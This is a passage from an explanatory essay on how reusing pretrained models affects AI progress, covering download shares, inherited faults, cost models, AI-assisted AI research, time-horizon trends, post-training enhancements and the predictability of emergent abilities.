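Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Since then many more uploaders have become popular, but not all of them pretrain models. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries that compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. One of these, lmstudio-community, publishes compressed versions and had the largest share of downloads of recent models, at 16.4%. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. Because many of the intermediaries' files are copies or adaptations of large companies' models, the table understates how much users depend on those companies, including the Chinese ones.

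Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using and adapting it even if its maker goes out of business or changes the licence for later versions. But few users could afford to pretrain a replacement, so they rely on somebody else to release the next base model. Download counts are an imperfect measure of this reliance, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while a hobbyist may download dozens and use none.

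### What leading companies carry over

The most capable models are mostly missing from these records because their makers do not publish the weights. They also say little about how each model relates to the one before it. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, and asks how much this would slow AI systems that were improving their own software. That question makes sense only if companies cannot simply keep adding improvements to the same weights.

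Developers can have good technical reasons to start over. A weight matrix for a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a layer that takes in 8,192, and a new design may have layers with no counterpart in the old one. Starting from old weights can also hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found that some small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch. And if the old model cost much less to train than the new one will, reusing its weights would save little.

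Companies do reuse weights between major pretraining runs. DeepSeek, for example, trained its reasoning model R1 from the weights of its general-purpose model V3, and Google built Gemini Robotics on Gemini 2.0. Forethought notes that this kind of post-training enhancement could allow fast progress without a new pretraining run. Outsiders can rarely tell from a version number whether a company pretrained a new model or kept training an old one, so they cannot easily count how often each happens.

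A company that starts from random weights still keeps its training text, code, tested settings and records of failed experiments. An older model can also write or filter training text for the new one, as GPT-4 did when it wrote LLaVA's instructions. These resources are much harder to trace than weights, and they may be more useful. A company that trains from scratch therefore still builds on earlier work, but it is mostly the company's own earlier work.

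### Inherited faults

Developers who start from a trained model also inherit its defects, including ones its makers never noticed. For example, the training settings that Kornblith and colleagues found to damage frozen features barely changed a network's ImageNet score, so its users had no warning.

A new model can inherit biases in the same way. A "heron" feature that partly responds to water may make the reserve's classifier miss a heron on a roof and mistake a riverside goose for one. If most of the reserve's own photographs show herons by the river, its test pictures will not reveal the problem. Fine-tuning can correct it, but only if the new photographs include enough herons in other places. Distillation also passes on biases, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers.

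When a system combines several models, one can override another. Vision-language models often miscount the legs in a picture of a three-legged chicken, apparently because the language model has learned that chickens have two. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that many such errors arise because image networks and language models organise concepts differently.

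Gideoni and colleagues start with the simplest possible connection, a single matrix that converts each concept's numbers in the image network into its numbers in the language model. A matrix preserves sums, so if the numbers for "zebra" equal those for "horse" plus those for "stripes" in the image network, the same must be true in the language model. They prove that an exact conversion exists only if every such relation in the first model also holds in the second.

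The researchers tested this with 15,455 analogies about 746 concepts, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For that example, they subtracted the numbers for "man" from those for "king", added those for "woman", and checked whether "queen" was among the ten concepts closest to the result. For the image networks, they averaged the features of several photographs of each concept. Every text model tested passed more than 75% of the time, and every image network less than 45%.

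Many of the analogies involve countries, cities or abstract ideas, which are hard to photograph, so the test favours text. But Gideoni and colleagues think that is part of the point, because pictures and words contain different information. In their example, two photographs of small birds on branches have captions with a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, but the pictures themselves have a similarity of −0.06. Larger models would not remove a difference that comes from the data. This also partly supports Yudkowsky's idea that separately trained systems have different internal languages, although LLaVA shows that a rough translation is often good enough.

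Joining two good backbones can create a fault that neither has alone. When Gideoni and colleagues left a concept out of the paired pictures and text used to join the models, the combined system failed to recognise it, even though each backbone had already learned it. Systems with better-matched backbones also made fewer errors on known problem tasks, but this correlation does not establish that mismatch causes all of those errors.

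Tracing a model's fault to its source is getting harder. Among the downloads Longpre and colleagues examined, the share going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation also tends to get shorter from parent model to descendant, and a third of the models on Hugging Face have none. A developer using a model several generations removed from the original may therefore be unable to find out what the original was trained on, or which of its known problems an earlier developer tried to fix.

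## Does reuse make AI capabilities advance faster?

People who build applications usually start from a trained model, while the companies with the most capable language models usually train each new generation from random weights. Reuse may therefore have different effects on how many applications people build and on how fast the best systems improve.

### The cost of a hundred applications

A simple cost model with invented figures shows how reuse affects the number of applications. Suppose that pretraining a backbone costs 1,000,000 in some currency, building an application from scratch costs 200,000, and building the same application on the backbone costs 10,000.

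| Applications | Total cost from scratch | Total cost with a shared backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 6 | 1,200,000 | 1,060,000 |
| 100 | 20,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000,000 | 11,000,000 |

Reusing a trained backbone becomes cheaper than training from scratch at the sixth application. A hundred applications cost 2 million instead of 20 million, and a thousand cost about an eighteenth as much as they would from scratch. The saving stays below a factor of 20 because each application still costs 10,000, compared with 200,000 from scratch. A developer who downloads the backbone for free saves money from the first application.

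The figure of 18 million saved on a hundred applications overstates the real saving, because many of the developers would never have spent 200,000 each. The reserve's staff might find 10,000 for a bird classifier, but if it cost 200,000 they would keep identifying birds by eye. Much of the benefit of reuse is therefore applications that would not otherwise exist.

The model also leaves out costs that a backbone does not reduce. If each application needs another 50,000 for testing, installation and staff training, the comparison is between 250,000 and 60,000, and the maximum saving from reuse falls from a factor of 20 to about 4. For a medical product that needs regulatory approval, these other costs could be most of the total.

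### A single jump or lasting growth?

Suppose all the developers together spend 2 million a year and build ten applications a year from scratch. If they instead spend half of the first year's budget on a backbone, they build 100 applications that year and 200 in each later year. Output then stays at 200 a year, so reuse has raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

The result is different if the backbone keeps improving. Suppose the developers spend 1 million every year on a new backbone, and each new one halves the cost of building an application.

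| Applications built in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On one backbone | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| On a new backbone each year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

Output now doubles every year for as long as the backbones improve at this rate, but other costs can stop this growth. With the additional 50,000 per application, developers who buy a new backbone each year go from about 17 applications a year towards a maximum of 20. They could build 33 a year if they kept the first backbone and spent the whole budget on applications.

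Real backbones have improved a great deal, though Fang and colleagues found that newer ones made almost no difference on four of six practical tasks. In this model, reuse passes a backbone's improvement on to every application but doesn't produce the improvement, which the developers pay for separately. In practice, backbones improve through larger training runs, new algorithms and better data.

Reuse can therefore speed up progress in the best systems only if earlier work makes the next backbone better or cheaper to develop. Successful applications can help indirectly by bringing in money for larger training runs. Combining existing ideas and using existing AI models to do the research can help more directly.

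### Growth by recombination

New systems often combine old parts, as LLaVA did with an image network and a language model. The economist Martin Weitzman based a model of economic growth on this process in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones, then can cross those too. With *n* components there are *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten components make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

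Most pairs are useless, though, and finding the good ones takes work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one pair in ten yields a useful new component and that researchers start with 20 components. If they could test every new pair, they would have 39 components after one year, 94 after two and 457 after three. If they can test only 100 pairs a year, they gain ten components each year and have 50 after three. Untested pairs keep accumulating, but they don't speed up progress. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to develop ideas into a usable form, more than the supply of ideas, ultimately limits growth.

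If this applies to AI, publishing ever more models and methods will not keep speeding up progress unless researchers can also test more combinations of them. Testing takes computing power and skilled people. The gains from good components can also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with changes to the Transformer.

Pretrained models can let researchers test more ideas. With low-rank adaptation, for example, a small laboratory can test an idea on a large model that it could never have trained. AI models that carry out experiments could increase the capacity for testing much more.

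### AI models that do AI research

Companies now use their existing models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for new ones. This is a form of reuse even when the new model starts from random weights. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI could do all of this research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. It defines software to include network designs, training methods, data and the programs around a model.

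Better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Suppose that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research the computers can do. Progress then accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 9 and 13.5 months.

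To estimate which effect is stronger, Forethought compared past improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers producing them. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. In its model, this means the feedback would overcome diminishing returns. The efficiency figures leave out completely new abilities, and these could make the feedback stronger.

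The main difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important algorithms save more as training runs grow, the same researchers would have made slower progress on a fixed amount of hardware. Forethought also cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the types studied had hardly improved on large problems. Rapid progress in one field of computing therefore may not continue or spread to others.

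### Bottlenecks

Forethought considers two obstacles in detail. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. It responds to both that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so developers could shorten them as they go.

How much the first obstacle matters depends on how well additional research work can replace experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

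software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Research labour includes work by both people and AI models, and research computing is the computing they use to test ideas. If both double, progress is twice as fast. If only labour doubles, progress is 1.46 times as fast, and with ten times the labour it is about 3.5 times as fast. Under this formula, adding AI researchers always speeds up progress, but much less than proportionally. Some economists expect a tighter limit, where more labour makes little difference unless computing grows too.

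A lack of suitable data can also slow progress. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Data for robotics and biology is slow to collect because someone has to record the demonstrations or test the proteins in a laboratory, and faster software does not shorten the time cells take to grow.

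Slow adoption limits the benefit to users more than it limits research. A company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, while a hospital may take years to approve and install a product based on that model.

### Research at Anthropic

Some direct evidence on the feedback loop has been available since November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up work at the company that makes the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They studied internal test results, surveys, and computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees.

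Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index. This index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped people with their work and did little of the research by itself.

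The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to AI as a whole, because a company that starts behind can improve unusually fast while it catches up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record.

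Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Separating the causes is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not responsible, but a company also uses computing for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing to test their additional ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for only 55% of the effect when labour and research computing grow by the same factor. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share of the acceleration was below half.

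This correction is inferred from what Anthropic had reason to do, not from a published record of its research computing. If Anthropic bought the additional computing only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase was itself an effect of AI, and an estimate of AI's total effect should include it.

Anthropic faces the same difficulty in its safety policy, which defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, where the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said only that it might be about to. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

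A faster pace does not necessarily mean that the pace will keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks how METR's findings bear on each:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models produced a large increase in labour.
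- More labour produces more research in total. Progress roughly doubled without hitting a limit on computing, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, but computing could still become a limit later.
- More research produces better models. Davidson became slightly more optimistic here, because part of the recent progress came from new methods such as reinforcement learning that turned out to be unusually productive.

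He concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but that it "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. In the cost model, that would be a one-time increase in the growth rate, which would matter much more than a one-time increase in the number of applications but much less than a growth rate that keeps rising.

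### The observed speed

Measures of the best systems all show rapid improvement, but they do not share a common scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. A rise from 1% to 30% on a test may be easier or harder than a rise from 30% to 60%. Any claim that AI progress is speeding up therefore applies only to the measure used.

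METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

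*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks in November 2026.

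The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

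Two other tests show large gains over a year or less. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the latest results. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

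| Test | Best model at launch | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Only the standard setup allows a fair comparison between models or with the results from March. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points from a change in how developers ran it, without a new pretraining run. This post-training enhancement raised the best score on the test. Improvements built on a finished model can therefore extend what the best systems do, as well as bring existing abilities to new uses.

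### From test scores to finished work

Progress looks slower on work that is hard to grade automatically. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgment needed in research.

Records from inside AI companies also give shorter horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's research was therefore probably only a few hours.

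Naam makes a similar comparison at a stricter standard of 80% success. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap is because METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four, which may be due to real work being messier than tests. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

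OpenAI's figures still show a substantial improvement in seven months, which is consistent with METR's finding that models are getting better quickly. But they suggest that this improvement contributes less to research than the time horizons alone would imply.

The gap is also large outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Releases could rise this much less than coding activity if coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The total work would then fall from 100% to 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77%, so the same people could release 1.3 times as much. The remaining work, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing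 the code and testing the product, acts like the additional 50,000 in the cost model.

The calculation assumes that more coding activity means faster coding, which may be wrong if programmers now write more code for each release. It also cannot explain the downloads. Users have limited time and may already have programs that meet their needs, so they won't necessarily use more software when it becomes cheaper.

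### What would isolate the effect of reuse?

None of these measures compares progress with reuse to progress without it. METR's time horizons, the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 measure what the best models can do, regardless of why they improved. Training budgets, algorithms, data and the use of AI in research all changed over the same months. Developers were also reusing weights, code and published methods long before the recent acceleration, so the existence of reuse cannot explain it. A change in the kind of reuse might explain it, since AI models that do research are much newer than pretrained backbones, but METR and Tadepalli could not cleanly separate this effect from that of computing. Demirer and colleagues' study comes closer to testing one tool, but it measures software output, not AI capabilities.

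A funder could fairly test how reuse affects the number of applications. It could give 200 similar projects the same budget, let only a random half use pretrained models, and after a year count the systems that work and that people use. Counting only finished prototypes would leave out the work between writing a program and putting it to use, which is the same problem that Demirer and colleagues found.

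To test this on the best systems, a company would need two research groups with similar staff, the same training data and the same total computing, including what their AI assistants use. One group could use current AI models for its research, and the other only models from two years earlier. Each would try to reduce the error of a new language model with a fixed training budget. If the first group did better, the cause would be its newer assistants, not more computing. The company could then let each group use its own improved models in the next round. The gains would be compounding if the ratio of the first group's rate of progress to the second's rose from round to round, whereas a constant ratio would indicate a single gain in speed.

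Such an experiment would be expensive, and the groups would have to keep their discoveries from each other. A company would probably run it with small models, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most important algorithms save less compute in small models than in large ones.

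## Does reuse make progress harder to anticipate?

People who call AI progress hard to anticipate may mean that little time passes between the first visible sign of a new ability and a working system. They may mean that forecasts are far off, as when a test score ends up 30 points above the prediction. Or they may mean that nobody can tell which tasks AI will master next, even when the average pace is as expected.

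These problems can occur separately. Suppose forecasters predict that next year's best model will solve 60 of 100 tasks, and they name the 60. The model does solve 60, but only 36 of them are tasks the forecasters named. Choosing 60 tasks at random would have done as well on average. The forecast of the total was correct, but it would not have helped a hospital that cared about one particular task.

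### Less warning, and errors in the same direction

Reuse most clearly reduces the warning outsiders get before an individual application appears. Training from scratch normally requires a large set of labelled pictures, and outsiders may notice a developer collecting them. But adapting a pretrained model can take minutes, as it did for Zeiler and Fergus, or hours, as with the robot model OpenVLA. Sometimes there is no preparation to notice, as when users discovered how well GPT-6 Astra could control robots only after OpenAI had released it.

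The release of a good backbone suggests that new applications are coming, but not which ones. Anyone who followed ImageNet networks in 2013 could have expected many new image classifiers, but could not have predicted that people would build them for potholes, guavas and star clusters.

A shared base also changes how forecast errors add up. Suppose a forecaster predicts test scores in 25 fields and is typically wrong by 10 points in each. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). But if all 25 fields use the same base model and the forecaster underrates that model, every prediction is too low and the average is wrong by 10 points too. This is worse for a government that has to prepare for changes in many fields at once, but it is easier to correct, because the forecaster can spot the mistake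 about the base model in the first few fields' results before the rest come in.

### Additions to a finished model

A model can also become more capable after its makers have finished and tested it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews such improvements, called post-training enhancements. They include better prompts, programs that coordinate several copies of a model, methods for choosing among many candidate answers, fine-tuning on better data, and tools such as a web browser.

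Different enhancements improve scores on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. They took the enhanced score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, then estimated the amount *C*′ that training would need to reach the same score without the enhancement. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

For example, Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat the much larger GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to increasing training computing more than 20-fold, though the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computing as the pretraining.

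The table shows some of the other estimates. One-time compute is given as a share of pretraining compute, and running compute as a multiple of what the plain model needs.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
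| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, then submitting the most common of many answers | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | Over 64 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

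Most of the enhancements had gains above 5. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about 1.6 years of algorithmic progress on the task in question.

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing behind GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more organisations can afford these amounts than can afford to pretrain a leading model, and any of them might find an enhancement that the model's makers missed.

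These gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower limits, taken from cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. The gains are often narrow. Learning to use a calculator does little to improve a model's translations, whereas more pretraining improves most abilities. Davidson and colleagues could not say how much several enhancements help when combined, or how the gains change as models grow. Some enhancements from 2023 are now standard. Companies train models to reason step by step before releasing them, so prompting them to do so adds less.

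Newer additions still improve results. A setup adapted for OpenAI's models raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match the best people at forecasting world events, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Start-ups usually build the specialised systems with additional forecasting software, so a good addition may improve forecasting as much as about six months of general progress does, though some of the lead may come from specialised training.

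Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, but these tests cover only the tools and prompts that the testers tried. Users may later get more out of the same weights with new ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous.

Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% on a hacking test dangerous and expects the coming year's enhancements to improve a model as much as five times the training computing would. If earlier models gained 15 points from each fivefold increase in computing, safeguards should start at 35%, which leaves a 15-point buffer. The right size for the buffer is hard to choose because estimates of the gains from enhancements range from the equivalent of about 5 times the training computing to several thousand times. A wide buffer restricts models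 that may never become dangerous. A company that keeps its weights private can retest a model when a new enhancement appears and change what it allows users to do. It cannot recall open weights, so the buffer for an open-weight model has to cover whatever anyone discovers later.

### A few numbers that predict many scores

If a shared base makes abilities rise together, it could make forecasting easier, because a few numbers would predict performance on many tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using 77 open language models from 21 families. They collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, then looked for combinations of scores that accounted for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an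 average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which reflect reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

Ruan and colleagues then used these three numbers to predict scores on other tasks. In simplified form, their formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × general ability + *b*₂ × reasoning + *b*₃ × programming

Here *p* is the model's score on the new task, from 0 to 1, and *a* and the three *b*s are fitted constants. If the right-hand side rises from −4 to 1 in steps of 1, the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Steady improvement in general ability can therefore look like almost no progress for a long time, followed by a rapid rise.

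Ruan and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. It worked well on four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and its predictions were much better than those based on the amount of computing used in training. A version fitted to weaker models also predicted GPT-4's scores on tasks that require many actions in a row. Another predicted how much step-by-step reasoning would help stronger models, so forecasters may be able to estimate in advance how much a known enhancement will help, though not foresee the invention of a new one. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September on 20 more models, including a version of Llama with 405 billion weights.

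The method works only if a test for the task already exists and some models score at least slightly above chance on it. It also predicts scores from other scores, so anyone who wants to know what next year's models will do must first forecast their general ability.

The common factor could come from shared methods and data rather than reused weights. Different organisations pretrained most of the 21 families separately, but they used similar designs and much the same public text, so abilities could rise together even if every developer trained from scratch.

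General ability has improved fairly regularly, but not at a constant rate. Over 18 months, METR's time horizon would grow 6-fold at its earlier rate and 32-fold at its recent one. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have correctly expected progress to continue but greatly underestimated how much.

Different companies' models also depart from the common pattern in different ways. Anthropic's Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The mathematics gap was within one point for two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These departures are small compared with the overall rise, but they help determine which tasks a new model masters first.

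### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that large language models' average error in predicting text falls along a smooth scaling law, yet their specific abilities are hard to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their account, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

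Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might come from how researchers score the answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and it gets credit only if all ten are right. Its chance of success is then its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
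|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5, while success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. Someone who measured accuracy on single steps could have anticipated the increase.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, though, because a user who needs a working program has little use for one that is 90% correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to one of the smoother measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which counts how many pieces of an answer must change to make it correct. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 needs only one change but is wrong by 7,000, so a smooth improvement on this measure may not reflect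 better arithmetic.

The same survey questions the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether a jump counts as emergence. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their "emergence score" is 8.5 (the range of 85 points divided by the median increase of 10). This is below the threshold, although most people would call the last increase a jump.

Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers tested models on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions at many points during training. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the right choice, and the squared error of the models' probabilities. All three began to improve markedly only when the pretraining error fell below a certain level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025),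 the researchers therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining error lack and models with lower error have. This definition helps forecasters who know the threshold, but finding the threshold for a new ability requires first training a model that crosses it.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes Lu and colleagues, who think that supposedly new abilities come from combining a model's memory and linguistic knowledge with examples in the prompt. If they are right, some surprises occur because people discover how to use a model only after it is finished, much as they do with post-training enhancements.

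Chance also affects whether a model can do a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random initial weights. On some tasks, models of the same size either succeeded reliably or failed completely, and larger models were more likely to succeed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

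*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers an explanation based on small language models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starts. The models gained certain abilities abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when they learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

Suppose 20% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 80% do at ten times that size. The average over many runs can rise smoothly between the two sizes, so researchers could forecast the odds. But a company that trains only one very large model still could not be sure beforehand whether it would have the ability. The largest model in the 2026 experiments had only 410 million weights. Leading models are far larger and may learn such simple patterns almost every time, in which case chance would matter only for abilities they can barely learn.

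### From pretraining error to test scores

Developers would like to predict an expensive model's abilities from small, cheap ones. Pretraining error is a natural starting point, because it follows scaling laws so well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and looked for a simple relation:

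task score = *a* × e^(*c* × *x*) + *b*

Here *x* measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed the formula closely. On the others, as models got better at predicting text, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or jumped. Sudden jumps are therefore only one of several ways predictions fail.

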